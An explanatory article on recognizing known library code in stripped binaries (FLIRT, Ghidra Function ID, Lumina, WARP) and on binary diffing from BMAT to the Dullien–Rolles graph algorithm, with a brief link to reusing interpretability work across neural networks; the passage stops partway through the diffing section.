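# Recognizing known library code and comparing binaries, and the same ideas applied to neural networks

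## Why analysts want to know which code they can skip

Reverse engineering means finding out how a program works without its source code. Reasons for doing it include keeping old systems compatible after the source has been lost, auditing the security of proprietary products, and analysing malware (Plohmann, 2022, *Classification, Characterization, and Contextualization of Windows Malware*). The analyst starts from a binary, a file of processor instructions that may contain thousands of functions. Analysts don't want to read them all and usually don't have to, because many come from libraries published long ago and many others are unchanged from the previous version of the program. Since the 1990s, analysts have built tools that recognize such code so that they can skip it. How safe this is depends on how well the tools recognize the code and on what the skipped code contains.

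### From source code to a stripped binary

The Harvey Mudd College lecture slides *Machine-Level Programming I* follow a small function called `sumstore` through the whole process. In C, the function has two statements. It takes two numbers and a memory address, passes the numbers to another function called `plus`, and stores the result at that address.

A compiler translates the C into assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions, and an assembler turns that notation into bytes. A linker then joins the separately compiled pieces, settles where each one will sit in memory, and writes the executable file. In the finished program `sumstore` occupies 14 bytes (addresses and bytes are in hexadecimal, and names such as `%rbx` stand for registers, the processor's own small storage slots):

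| Address | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400595 | 53 | `push %rbx` | saves the old content of a register |
| 400596 | 48 89 d3 | `mov %rdx,%rbx` | keeps the destination address there |
| 400599 | e8 f2 ff ff ff | `call plus` | runs the other function |
| 40059e | 48 89 03 | `mov %rax,(%rbx)` | writes its result to the destination |
| 4005a1 | 5b | `pop %rbx` | restores the register |
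| 4005a2 | c3 | `ret` | goes back to the caller |

The name of an instruction without its operands, such as `mov` or `call`, is its mnemonic.

A disassembler, the analyst's basic tool, turns the bytes back into instructions, but it cannot recover the original C. The variable names are already missing from the table, and the names `sumstore` and `plus` survive only because the file also contains a list of symbols, which the processor does not need. Stripping the binary removes that list, leaving the same 14 bytes as an anonymous function at 400595 that calls another anonymous function at 400590. In an example from the Harvey Mudd slides, a disassembler opens the Microsoft Word executable, reports that it has no symbols, and prints instructions with only addresses beside them.

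In source code, a function is a named piece of code that other code can call. In a binary, an analyst has to reconstruct it from basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with one entry and one exit. `sumstore` has no branches, so it is a single block (by the common convention that a call does not end one). A second classroom function, `absdiff`, from Carnegie Mellon, returns the distance between two numbers by subtracting the smaller from the larger. Compiled with light optimization, it has eight instructions in three blocks. One block compares the numbers and either falls through or jumps, and the other two each do one of the subtractions and return. A function's control-flow graph shows its blocks as points, with an arrow for every way execution can pass between them. A program's call graph has functions as points and calls as arrows, so it would contain an arrow from `sumstore` to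 `plus`. An analyst can recover most of both graphs from a stripped binary, because they can be worked out from the instructions alone.

Most programs also call functions from libraries, for instance to print text or reserve memory. With dynamic linking, the executable only refers to the library, and the operating system loads it when the program starts. Those references show an analyst some of what the program can do, as *An Automated and Comprehensive Framework for IoT Botnet Detection and Analysis (IoT-BDA)* (2021) points out. With static linking, the linker copies the library's code into the executable. Once somebody strips the executable, nothing marks where the programmer's code ends and the library's begins. *Identifying runtime libraries in statically linked linux binaries* (Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez, 2025) explains that people who write malware for Linux and for connected devices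 like static linking because the program runs regardless of which libraries the victim's machine has, and is harder to analyse.

### How much of a program is not new

The classic figures come from *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology*, in which Hex-Rays, the maker of the disassembler IDA, describes its method of recognizing libraries. With one well-known compiler, a "Hello, world!" program, which only prints a greeting, contained 58 library functions and one function written by the programmer, `main()`. Hex-Rays reports that library functions made up half of all functions in real programs on average, but it does not say which programs it counted. The figures are also old, since the text describes version 3.6 of IDA and discusses programs for MS-DOS and OS/2, which places it in the 1990s.

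Plohmann's thesis has a newer measurement, with a method readers can inspect. He compared 2,056 samples of Windows malware, from 663 families, with 1,117 files of library code. He left out functions of fewer than ten instructions because they produce too many false matches. Library matches accounted for 15.4% of the functions and 20.28% of the code by size.

That is well short of half, though the two figures don't really conflict. Plohmann thinks his is more likely a lower limit than an upper one. He collected his reference libraries in 2020, often in their latest versions, while malware authors tend to use much older ones, and his samples of the code that Microsoft's compiler adds covered C but not C++. He also excluded Go and Delphi programs because these languages add large libraries to every program, which would have distorted a count of third-party code, though analysts would want to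 skip that code too. There seems to be no equivalent recent figure for ordinary commercial software. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) reports that the security company Black Duck found open-source components in nearly all the codebases it audited, but this measures how many programs borrow code, not how much of each program is borrowed.

Even a program that does nothing can contain hundreds of functions. Plohmann's reference collection includes 118 builds of an "empty" project, made with many versions of Microsoft's development tools. The project's `main()` only returns zero, yet the builds contain 112,481 functions in total, or about 950 each.

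Newer languages have made the problem worse. Microsoft's *Unveiling RIFT* (2025) compares two versions of a small program that downloads a file, one written in C++ and the other in Rust. The C++ version had fewer than 100 functions and the Rust version almost 10,000. Part of the gap arises because the C++ program loaded its libraries dynamically, while the Rust program included its own. Those were Rust's default settings, though, so the Rust version is roughly what an analyst will encounter. Go is similar. In *Analyzing a "Simple" Golang Program in x64dbg & Ghidra*, the blogger ashpool compiled a "Hello, World!" program of a few lines and found 1,147 functions, about twenty times the Hex-Rays count. As a result, according to the security company SentinelOne, analysts of Go malware spend long stretches in standard code and miss the small part that the malware's author wrote.

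This problem is still unsolved. In *Study of Binaries Created with Rust through Reverse Engineering*, written for the Japanese incident response centre JPCERT/CC, Kamei (2026) judged that knowledge of how to analyse Rust malware was still insufficient compared with that for C and C++. One of the study's 23 topics is identifying statically linked library code.

### Why the same source gives different bytes

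The same library function can compile to different bytes, so analysts can't always recognize it by looking up its bytes. The differences arise at several stages.

Addresses are the mildest case. In `sumstore`, the last four bytes of the call instruction encode the distance to `plus`, which begins 14 bytes before the instruction that follows the call. If the linker puts `plus` somewhere else, those bytes change, even though nobody has edited `sumstore`. Hex-Rays explains that the compiler leaves zeros in place of such addresses because they have not been assigned yet. The linker fills in most of them, and the operating system fills in others when it loads the program. A function that refers to nothing outside itself can keep the same bytes after linking, as the course notes of Harvard CS 61 show with a ten-byte function that has a branch but no call. Some linkers, however, replace whole instructions.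 Hex-Rays describes one that turned a long-distance call into three shorter instructions with the same effect.

Optimization can change the code further. A programmer can ask a compiler for faster code at several levels, and each level may produce different instructions. When Kutztown University's *Machine Programming Control* compiles `absdiff` at a higher level than before, the branch disappears. The new version calculates both differences, then picks one with a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. Three basic blocks become one, so a comparison of control-flow graphs would find two different shapes for the same source function. In the Harvard notes' odder examples, a multiplication by 13 becomes two instructions meant for calculating addresses, and a recursive function that does many pointless multiplications but always returns zero becomes code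 that just returns zero.

Inlining is the optimization that causes the most trouble for anyone looking for library functions. The compiler copies the body of a function into the place that calls it and removes the call. In the Harvard example, one function adds 2 to a number, and a second function calls it and adds 1 to the result. After inlining, the second function adds 3, and both the call and the original addition are gone. Compilers can also duplicate functions. A generic function is written to work on many types of data, and *Decompiling Rust* (2025) describes how the Rust compiler makes a separate copy for each type the program uses it with, so one function in the source can appear several times in the binary. *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries* (2021) reports that IDA and its free rival Ghidra fail more often than not to recover the calls to library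 functions in optimized code.

The compiler and its version also matter. In Plohmann's empty programs, Microsoft's tools add from 681 bytes of code, in a dynamically linked build from 2003, to 469,193 bytes, in a statically linked debugging build from the 2017 edition. Finally, different processor architectures have different instruction sets, so comparing the raw bytes of code for an ARM chip, the kind in most phones, with those for an Intel chip is close to meaningless.

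Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues, in *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, define two binary functions as similar if they come from the same source code, whatever the compiler, version, settings or architecture. This definition suits an analyst, who wants to know whether somebody already understands the code, but it means that two similar functions may have almost no bytes in common.

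### What an analyst asks

Three questions keep coming back. Is this function known? What changed since the last version? Where have I seen something like it?

When a function matches a labelled library function, the analyst learns its name, can often consult public documentation, and doesn't have to read the code. Comparing versions is useful after a security update, because the flaw it repaired is most likely in the functions that changed. It also helps with malware. Plohmann notes that an analyst who already knows a family can go straight to the new code. When there is no exact counterpart, analysts can search for similar code. Marcelli and colleagues give the example of a vulnerable function that developers have copied into many products, where finding the other copies lets developers repair them too. The same kind of search can group related malware samples.

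If a tool fails to recognize a library function, an analyst wastes an hour reading it. But if the tool gives the attacker's code a library's name, the analyst may not read that code, which is why Hex-Rays treats a false match as worse than a missed one.

Correctly labeled library code can still be vulnerable. Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez point out that a statically linked program keeps the flaws of its libraries until someone relinks it with fixed versions. The copies can be very old. Among the malware samples in which Plohmann found the compression library zlib, 15 contained a version from 1998. Someone studying what the malware does can reasonably skip zlib, but someone looking for vulnerabilities in a product that contains the same version should probably start there.

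Researchers who study neural networks would also like to avoid repeating work. A network processes each input layer by layer, and the numbers it computes at a layer are that layer's activations. A feature is a direction in the space of those activations that represents something a person can interpret, such as a mention of a legal contract. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Fine-tuning is further, narrower training that turns a base model, which has finished its main training, into a fine-tuned model. Working out a single circuit can take people weeks, and developers keep releasing new networks, many of them fine-tuned from older ones. Researchers would therefore like to reuse their labels from one network to the next and, after fine-tuning, examine only what changed. But separately trained networks have no common source, as two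 copies of a library function do, so researchers need evidence that the networks contain the same part at all.

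## Recognizing library functions by signature, 1996 onward

The disassembler IDA has recognized library functions since 1996, when version 3.6 introduced FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology), according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*. FLIRT uses a database of functions from known libraries, and IDA checks at every byte of a new program whether one of those functions could start there. If one does, IDA labels it with its library name and sometimes adds a comment.

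FLIRT stores a short pattern for each library function instead of the function itself. Hex-Rays estimated that all versions of all vendors' libraries would fill tens of gigabytes, when users of 1990s personal computers could not spare even hundreds of megabytes for a disassembler. It also could not legally distribute other companies' libraries with its product. A checksum for each function (a short number calculated from its bytes) would have taken little space too, but it would have varied from program to program because the linker fills in different addresses, as in the call inside `sumstore`.

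### How FLIRT tells functions apart

A pattern is the first 32 bytes of a function, with the variable bytes masked. For `sumstore` it would begin `53 48 89 D3 E8 .. .. .. .. 48 89 03 5B C3`, where the dots replace the distance to `plus` and match any bytes. The function has only 14 bytes, so 18 more masked positions would follow.

Compilers tend to open functions with the same few instructions, so many patterns begin alike. FLIRT therefore keeps them in a tree that stores shared bytes only once. Hex-Rays illustrates this with four functions from an old DOS library:

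```
55 8B EC
├─ 0E FF 76 04 ...         _registerbgidriver
└─ 1E
   ├─ 07 8A 66 04 ...      _biosdisk
   └─ B4
      ├─ 1A C5 56 04 ...   _setdta
      └─ 2F CD 21 06 ...   _findfirst
```

IDA compares bytes as it moves down the tree, following one branch at each fork and ignoring the rest. The number of comparisons therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of functions in the file, which matters because IDA repeats the search at every position in the program.

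The first 32 bytes are often not enough to tell two functions apart. `_chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, and `_access`, which checks them, have the same pattern and so share a leaf of the tree. FLIRT then calculates a CRC16, a 16-bit checksum, over the bytes from the 33rd up to the next variable byte. For `_chmod` this covers 20 bytes and gives 5F33 (in hexadecimal), and for `_access` it covers 18 bytes and gives 9A62. The signature file stores the length with the checksum so that IDA can read the same number of bytes. Two unrelated runs of bytes have about a 1 in 65,536 chance of sharing a CRC16.

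The checksum is less useful when the next variable byte comes early. `_tolower` and `_toupper`, which change the case of a letter, have the same first 32 bytes and the same three bytes before the next variable one. Their checksums therefore match, so FLIRT looks for a later position at which all the functions on the leaf differ. It finds one 12 bytes after the checksummed stretch, where `_tolower` has 00 and `_toupper` has FF.

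`_strupr` and `_strlwr`, which convert a whole string to upper or lower case, have identical fixed bytes. They differ only in whether they call `_toupper` or `_tolower`, and the pattern masks the called address. FLIRT therefore records the name of the called function and where the call occurs. IDA can use this only after it has named the called function, so it leaves the decision to a second pass. If it never recognizes `_tolower`, it will not recognize `_strlwr` either.

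Even this does not distinguish `_remove` from `_unlink`. Both delete a file, and in the library that Hex-Rays examined they have the same fixed bytes and refer to the same names. Hex-Rays calls this a collision and says collisions are surprisingly frequent, especially in C++ libraries. According to its text from the 1990s, only artificial intelligence could resolve such cases, and the person who makes the signature file has to choose the name. Artificial intelligence probably would not help with `_remove` either, because the function itself does not contain the information needed to identify it.

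It also doesn't matter much which of those two names IDA picks, since both describe the code correctly. Current software still has this ambiguity. Binarly's *Troubleshooting guide*, written for users of a vulnerability scanner, warns that one sample of a program may contain `memcmp` where another sample of the same version contains `bcmp`, because one is an alias of the other in the GNU C library. Collisions do more harm when the names mean different things. Two otherwise unrelated C++ classes can each have a small function that compiles to the same bytes, and the wrong label may send an analyst looking for a class that the program doesn't use.

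### The cost of avoiding wrong names

Hex-Rays wanted FLIRT to make no false matches, writing that "it is better not to recognize than to recognize wrongly." FLIRT therefore ignores functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer by name to something outside themselves. For other short functions, it always stores any such reference, although this makes some true matches harder to find. Hex-Rays also gives an example of a function it would rather not recognize, whose five instructions save a register, set the result to zero, restore the register and return. Any programmer might write a function that returns zero, so a library's name for it would often be wrong.

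Some of the functions at risk are important. In Borland's C++ libraries for OS/2, Hex-Rays found 20 functions that did nothing except pass control to another function, including `read()` and `write()`. An analyst would want those two labelled because they show where a program handles data. But the 20 functions differ only in where they pass control, so IDA can name one only if it has already named the function it leads to. Hex-Rays made one exception, for the short C functions that test for a type of character, such as a letter or digit. These look up the answer in a table, so FLIRT stores a checksum of the table.

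It is unclear how many functions FLIRT misses in a typical program because of this caution. In Hex-Rays' own "Hello, world!" test, it recognized every function but one, which was a single jump instruction, and made no false matches. That test was close to the easiest possible, since the program was tiny and the compiler well known. Hex-Rays expected false matches to turn up eventually.

FLIRT can also miss differences between functions because it checks so little of each one. In `_chmod`, the pattern and the checksum together end at byte 52, so IDA could give the same name to a later version that differed only after that point. This is convenient for an analyst who wants to know roughly what the function does, but a FLIRT name is weak evidence of whether the program contains the repaired version of a library or whether somebody has tampered with it.

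### From a library to a signature file

Making signatures takes two programs. In Hex-Rays' original account, `parselib` reads a compiled library and writes a text file with the pattern, checksum and name of each function. `sigmake` then turns this pattern file into a compact signature file. Only `parselib` depends on the library's format, so Hex-Rays could add support for other formats without changing `sigmake`.

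When `sigmake` finds collisions, it lists them in another text file. *Plugin focus*, a guide by Unterbrink, a researcher at the security group Cisco Talos, describes two ways to continue. The analyst can edit the list to choose between the functions by hand, or delete the comment lines at the top and let `sigmake` settle the collisions itself.

Libraries were generally 100 to 500 times as large as the signature files made from them. The signature file for version 2 of MFC, Microsoft's large C++ library for Windows programs, contained 33,634 function names. It took up 2.5 megabytes before compression and 700 kilobytes after, or about 21 bytes per function. Names accounted for about 95% of a typical signature file, so the patterns took up little space.

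IDA chooses which signatures to load by identifying the compiler that built the program. A compiler adds its own startup code to every program, and this code runs before the programmer's `main()`. Each executable format has its own startup signature file, such as `exe.sig` for DOS, and IDA compares it with the code at the program's entry point to identify the compiler. IDA then loads only the signatures made for that compiler, which reduces the risk of giving a function from one compiler's library the name of a similar function from another's. The startup signature file also contains instructions for finding `main()`, where the analyst will usually want to begin. Hex-Rays had to write these instructions by hand.

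### Where exact patterns break

A signature works only if the new program contains the same bytes, apart from the masked ones, as the library the signature was made from. Unterbrink thinks IDA will probably never come with signatures for every combination of library version, compiler and settings. When the right signature file is missing, the analyst has to find out how the author built the program, perhaps from version numbers left in its text, then compile the library the same way and make new signatures.

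The number of signature files grows quickly with the number of versions and processor architectures. Binarly's *Signatures* explains how to use FLIRT signatures to look for a 2026 vulnerability in `telnetd`, a program for remote logins. Its example folder has 24 signature files, covering six versions of the program on four architectures. The scanner tries the files for every version on the matching architecture.

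Adding signatures does not solve the problem of inlining, because FLIRT matches the beginning of a function and an inlined function no longer has one. If the function it was inlined into also belongs to a library, that function's pattern may change too.

Small differences in compiled code can stop a pattern from matching, as Unterbrink found with Nim, a language some malware authors use. He compiled Nim's standard library and made signatures from it, then used the same compiler and optimization settings to build a four-line program that prints a greeting. IDA recognized far too few of the program's functions. It did not name `echoBinSafe`, the function that does the printing, even though the signature file contained a pattern for it. The library's copy of the function was similar to the program's, but it prepared its memory differently and included extra calls, such as one that stops two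 threads from running the same code at once.

Nim's developers do not support building the library in a form that would have given Unterbrink the right bytes. He worked around this with a script that reads the library's source code and writes programs that call its functions with made-up arguments. The compiler puts the functions into these programs just as it would in an ordinary Nim program, so he could make signatures from the compiled programs. Writing the part of the script that parses Nim's syntax took more than a week.

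Go causes trouble mainly because it needs so many signatures. In *No symbols?*, the security company Trellix generated 80.5 million signatures for Ghidra. Of these, 48.5 million covered the versions of Go up to 1.21 and 28.2 million covered Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, so two projects made up about 95% of the total. Even stripped Go programs usually contain a table that the language once used to link crashes to lines of source code, and analysts can recover function names from it without signatures.

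Trellix describes no such advantage for Rust, and a signature made from one program's copy of a generic function may not match another program's copy. Hex-Rays' *Overview* of FLIRT describes a newer tool that generates Rust signatures on demand, so analysts no longer depend entirely on files prepared in advance.

### Ghidra's Function ID

Ghidra, the free reverse-engineering toolkit released by the US National Security Agency, has its own library recognizer, Function ID, which reads whole functions rather than just their first bytes. Janssens de Bisthoven and Rasoamanana (2022), in *OpenFunctionID*, explain that it calculates two hashes, which are fixed-length numbers that almost always change if the input changes. The full hash covers the mnemonics of all the instructions, the registers they use and some information about how they address memory. It leaves out specific constants, so moving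 the function to another address does not change it. The specific hash also covers constants, though according to Tarlogic's *Function Identification in ESP32 Firmware Using Ghidra FIDB*, it excludes those related to addresses. Two functions that differ only in whether they add 5 or 7 to a number would have the same full hash but different specific hashes.

Function ID then scores each candidate by the number of matching instructions and by whether the functions it calls, or that call it, also match. As in the `_strupr` example, these calls help distinguish similar functions, but here they also raise the scores of candidates that would not otherwise be confused. Ghidra applies the name if only one remains above the threshold, and can list them all if several remain.

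Ghidra's *Function ID Plug-in* reports that false matches occur mostly with small functions, for two reasons. Very short functions can match by chance if the database is large enough, and other functions are common idioms. For example, a destructor, which cleans up when a program has finished with an object, may check that a certain field is not zero and then free the memory it points to. A destructor for an unrelated object may do exactly the same.

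Raising the threshold removes many of these mistakes, but also some correct matches. FLIRT's makers largely fixed this trade-off in advance, but Ghidra lets the analyst adjust it and change the rules for individual entries. Its developers consider the most useful change to be requiring at least one caller or called function to match too. Another change requires the specific hash to match, which helps when an idiom contains a telltale constant. As a last resort, the analyst can stop an entry from ever matching. The opposite setting is for functions that are short but distinctive.

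The biggest practical limit on Function ID may be its databases. In 2022, Janssens de Bisthoven and Rasoamanana found that Ghidra came with ten, all made from Microsoft's Visual Studio libraries for Intel-type processors. They covered 2 of the 206 combinations of processor and compiler that Ghidra supported. A volunteer using the name threatrack had published databases with 959,055 more entries, but added most of them in two months of 2019 and then stopped. That project inspired Trellix's much larger collection. *SightHouse automated function identification*, from the security company Quarkslab, describes the constant work of finding, compiling and processing new libraries as a particular challenge for researchers.

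Building signatures is most worthwhile where many programs share one build environment. Tarlogic's example is the ESP32, a cheap chip common in connected devices. Each version of the manufacturer's development kit normally uses one fixed compiler. By compiling the kit's example projects, Tarlogic produced a database of 23,361 functions and left out 12,810 others, mostly duplicates. Tarlogic still advises compiling everything twice, once optimized for speed and once for size, because the analyst may not know which setting the device's maker chose.

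Naming library functions can also prevent wrong conclusions about who wrote a program. Trellix compared AcidRain and AcidPour, two malware programs that erase devices, and found that most of their shared code came from uClibc, a small C library. That overlap is weak evidence that the same people wrote both, though Trellix also found that they erase certain folders in a similar way.

There are few published measurements of Function ID's accuracy. *Function Identification Threats in Embedded Systems* (2024) tested it on 30 builds of the compression library zlib, which varied in version, compiler and settings, using a database made from each. Two-thirds of the databases matched more functions in their own build than in any other. The remaining third matched as many in at least one other build, but never more. The test measured whether Function ID can tell builds apart, not how often it gives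 a wrong name. The results suggest that a database can be useful for builds other than the one it came from, but also that a match will not always show which version a program contains. Someone looking for an old, vulnerable zlib would need to know the version.

### Shared databases: Lumina and WARP

Hex-Rays' Lumina is a server where IDA users can share what they have learned about functions. Hex-Rays' *Overview* of Lumina explains that IDA calculates an MD5 hash, a 128-bit fingerprint, for each function and sends it to the server. If the server has an entry with that hash, IDA can apply the name, parameters and comments from that entry. The overview does not specify which bytes IDA masks before it calculates the hash.

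Lumina can therefore recognize any function that another user has already worked on, including malware that was never part of a library. Unterbrink found that it usually identified one of Nim's startup functions in stripped programs, from which he could find the author's code. However, its names are only as reliable as the users who upload them. Janssens de Bisthoven and Rasoamanana quote an early warning from Hex-Rays that Lumina had no protection against collisions or "database poisoning", the deliberate uploading of false information. When two users describe the same function, the server now scores both descriptions for quality and keeps the better one, but a detailed description can still be wrong.

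In a bulk download from Lumina, IDA looks up only functions of at least 16 bytes. Hex-Rays' *Lumina* recommends saving a snapshot first because the results may overwrite the analyst's own notes. In a bulk upload, IDA skips functions smaller than 32 bytes and those that still have automatic names. Since IDA 9.5, the public server has also held 50 million curated signatures, which Hex-Rays extracted from software packages, compilers and system images. These should make the server less dependent on user uploads.

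Hex-Rays has continued to maintain FLIRT alongside Lumina. Because a program's startup code identifies only its compiler, analysts often had to guess which other libraries the program contained and try signature files one by one. The FLIRT Manager in IDA 9.0, since renamed IDA Feeds, tests thousands of signature files at once and suggests which to apply. Hex-Rays released it with new signatures for Go 1.10 to 1.23, Rust 1.77 to 1.81 and many C and C++ libraries, and promised to update them whenever the original software changes.

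Binary Ninja, a competing commercial disassembler, turned on its own system, WARP, by default in 2025. According to Binary Ninja's *Get Back To WARP* (2025), WARP first zeroes out any instruction that refers to a movable address, then calculates an identifier for each basic block from the resulting bytes. To combine these into one identifier for the function, it sorts them by the blocks' starting addresses, from highest to lowest, and hashes the list with a standard method called UUIDv5, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. Because the rule is public, other disassemblers can produce the same identifiers and share the same data. The developers planned an online service to which Binary Ninja would send only a function's identifier.

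A match can look unique only because the database lacks the other functions with the same code. WARP's developers counted the functions it named in six binaries before and after an update. In one binary the number fell, which they considered an improvement. They had added libraries to the database, so some functions that used to have one possible name now had several, and WARP no longer named them. The lost names had all begun with `Concurrency::`, a label that Windows analysts often see wrongly attached to small C++ functions. SigKit, WARP's predecessor, regularly gave the C++ function that frees memory the name of the one that reserves it.

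The number of matches does not show how many of the names are correct, and the developers did not publish an error rate. A larger database also does not help with a function that has changed by even one fixed instruction, because its identifier will be different. Binary Ninja's plans include matching by degree of similarity.

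## Matching two versions of a program by structure, 1999–2005

An analyst who has studied one version of a program wants to read only what changed in the next. Library signatures don't help much, because they cover only library code and tolerate few differences in the bytes. The analyst needs binary diffing, which pairs the functions of two binaries and lists those that were changed, added or removed. Analysts call it patch diffing when they use it to find out what a security update fixed.

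The Unix tool `diff` has compared text files since 1974. Haq and Caballero (2019), in *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity*, trace the comparison of binaries to the 1990s, when networks were slow and it was worth sending customers a small patch instead of a whole new file. The early patching tools treated a program as a string of bytes. In 1999 Baker and colleagues built EXEDIFF, which disassembled both versions first. They had noticed that many differences, such as shifted addresses, were side effects of compilation and not edits by a programmer. EXEDIFF left these differences out of the patch and reconstructed them when the customer installed it.

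An analyst also wants to separate edits from side effects, but only in order to ignore the side effects.

### Matching by name and by instruction

BMAT, another tool from 1999, was the first to pair functions and basic blocks. Wang, Pierce and McFarling (2000) built it to reuse profiles, not for security. A profile records how a program behaves in use, which helps a compiler optimize it. Collecting a good profile of a large program takes a long time, so BMAT carried the profile of an older build over to the matching parts of the new one.

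*Methods for comparing versions of a program*, a Microsoft patent by Wang, McFarling and colleagues filed in 2000, describes matching functions in stages. The method first matches functions whose full names agree, including the types of their inputs and outputs. It then compares hashes of the remaining functions' code. Next, it matches functions with similar names if enough of their blocks have the same hash, and finally functions with enough such blocks regardless of name. The strictest hash covers every instruction with all its operands, a looser one ignores which of certain registers the compiler chose, and the loosest covers only the operation each instruction performs.

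BMAT's method suits a company comparing its own programs, because the company has all the names. Oh (2009), in *Fight against 1-day exploits*, judged that BMAT depended heavily on them. Without names, BMAT has only the hashes, which Haq and Caballero note are sensitive to the order of instructions. If the compiler swaps two independent instructions, the block does the same thing but has a different hash.

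Sabin (2004), in *Comparing binaries with graph isomorphisms*, proposed a method for finding what a security patch had changed. It starts at the program's entry points, pairs basic blocks according to their instructions, and reports a change where it can't pair them. According to Halvar Flake, a rival, Sabin's paper mentioned that about 3–5% of instructions change between two versions of a program. Flake used this figure to argue that Sabin's method raised too many false alarms. Sabin expected to release his tool later in 2004, but according to Oh he never did, so outsiders could not check Flake's claim.

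Even when only a few percent of instructions differ, an analyst has a lot to read. *BinHunt* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2008) examines a security patch for the archiving program tar, which has about 41,000 instructions. The patch only rearranged one loop, but if 3–5% of these instructions differed, an analyst would have to look at between 1,200 and 2,100 of them. In the paper's other example, a patch added five lines of code to one function of the compression program gzip. After recompilation, none of gzip's 75 non-empty functions had exactly the same instructions as before, mainly because the compiler had put the basic blocks in a different order.

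The slides for Flake's *Structural Comparison of Executable objects* (2004) explain how a small edit to the source can change many parts of the binary. If a programmer adds a field to a data structure, the later fields move, which changes the offset in every instruction that uses them. A few new lines can make the compiler assign registers differently. When a block grows, the compiler may even reverse the condition of a branch in an unrelated function and swap the two blocks that the branch leads to. Flake concluded that the overwhelming majority of changes in a binary are irrelevant.

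### From instructions to graphs

In 2003 the security researcher Thomas Dullien, under the pseudonym Halvar Flake, gave a talk called *More fun with Graphs*. He began with the weaknesses of pattern signatures such as FLIRT's and proposed ignoring the instructions almost entirely. Compilers freely change registers and reorder instructions, but they less often change which blocks lead to which, or which functions call which. He therefore treated a program as a call graph in which each function is itself a control-flow graph.

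Comparing two such graphs strictly means looking for an isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing of their points that preserves every arrow. This can take far too long for large graphs, and two versions of a program usually don't have one anyway, because programmers add and remove functions. Flake settled for a partial pairing. He looked for "fixed points", pairs of functions that were almost certainly the same, and worked outward from them.

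To find fixed points, he described each function by its number of basic blocks, edges (arrows) between them, and calls to other functions. `absdiff` has three blocks, two edges and no calls, so its triple is (3, 2, 0). The triple doesn't depend on registers or the order of instructions, but adding an `if` changes it, and so do some optimizations. When the compiler replaces the branch in `absdiff` with a conditional move, the triple becomes (1, 0, 0), which many other small functions share.

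Flake's *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (2004), the first published version, matched two functions only if they had the same triple and no other function in either program had it. The algorithm then repeated the search among the functions called by each matched pair, where there were fewer candidates and so fewer that shared a triple by chance. It also merged blocks that Microsoft's linker had split for no logical reason. On two versions of the Windows library `wininet.dll`, with 2,310 and 2,321 functions, it matched 1,522, or about two thirds, in about three minutes.

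### The 2005 algorithm

Dullien and Rolf Rolles published an improved version the next year in *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects*. It no longer required identical triples and added more ways to narrow the candidates. The algorithm has two building blocks.

A *selector* takes a function *x* from the old program and a set *K* of candidates from the new one. It treats the triples as points in space and measures the straight-line distance between them. For triples (b, e, c) and (b′, e′, c′) this is

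√((b − b′)² + (e − e′)² + (c − c′)²)

If exactly one candidate in *K* is nearest to *x*, the selector returns it. If two or more tie, it returns nothing.

A *property* picks out the functions in both programs that share some trait, so the selector has fewer candidates to choose from. Dullien and Rolles used names where available, references to the same text string, the number of callers, the number of functions called, whether a function calls itself, and a number called the small primes product, explained below. They got the best results by combining all of them.

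The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. For each property, collect the functions that have it in the old and new programs, and use the selector to look for pairs among them.
2. For each pair found so far, take the callers of both functions and use the selector to look for pairs among these callers.
3. Do the same with the functions that the two call.
4. Alternate between callers and called functions until no new pairs turn up.

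Suppose that an analyst has named the six functions of an invented program that receives and stores messages:

```
main (6, 8, 2)
├─ read (12, 17, 2)
│  ├─ trim (4, 5, 0)
│  └─ fail (5, 6, 0)
└─ save (9, 12, 2)
   ├─ pad (4, 5, 0)
   └─ fail
```

In the next version the programmer adds a check to `read`, which jumps to an existing error exit if a message is too long. The check splits a block in two and adds two edges. The new program is stripped, and its functions are in a different order:

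```
f4 (6, 8, 2)
├─ f6 (9, 12, 2)
│  ├─ f1 (4, 5, 0)
│  └─ f3 (5, 6, 0)
└─ f2 (13, 19, 2)
   ├─ f3
   └─ f5 (4, 5, 0)
```

Two properties are enough to start the matching. Each program has a known entry point, so `main` matches `f4` (the example leaves out the compiler's startup code). `fail` refers to the text "bad length", and only `f3` does so in the new program, so `fail` matches `f3`. Searching the whole program for `trim` would not yet find a unique match, because `f1` and `f5` are equally close to it.

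The algorithm moves down from `main` and `f4` and compares `read` only with `f2` and `f6`. The distance from `read` to `f2` is √(1² + 2² + 0²), or about 2.2, and to `f6` it is √(3² + 5² + 0²), or about 5.8, so the selector picks `f2`. It matches `save` to `f6`, which has the same triple. In the next round, the algorithm compares `trim` only with the functions that `f2` calls. `trim` is at distance 0 from `f5` and about 1.4 from `f3`, so the selector picks `f5`, and the earlier tie with `f1` no longer matters. The algorithm matches `pad` to `f1` in the same way.

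All six functions now have partners, and the analyst can copy the names across. Only `read` has a different triple from its partner, so that is the function to examine. The algorithm could also have started from the bottom of the call graph, since `read` and `save` call `fail`, just as `f2` and `f6` call `f3`.

If `read` had called both `trim` and `pad`, their identical triples would have left them tied. Such ties can occur even when a program is compared with itself. Bourquin, King and Robbins's *BinSlayer* (2013) compared a small program with itself using only triples, and three functions were left unmatched. Two of them had the same triple. The third became unique only after the algorithm had matched other functions, so repeating the opening search would have found it.

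Matching by distance creates a different risk. The 2005 definition sets no maximum distance, although Flake's 2004 slides mention a threshold, so the selector accepts a sole candidate however different the two functions are. This could happen when an update replaces a function's only callee with something unrelated. A wrong pair can also lead to others, because the algorithm then compares the callers and callees of the mismatched functions. Gao and colleagues criticized the algorithm for this and designed their own method to go back and replace bad matches, but it takes much more computing time.

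### Inside a matched function

The 2004 version could show that `read` had changed, but not which of its 13 basic blocks had. Analysts had to find small changes in large functions by hand. Dullien and Rolles addressed this by running the same algorithm again on the basic blocks of each matched pair of functions.

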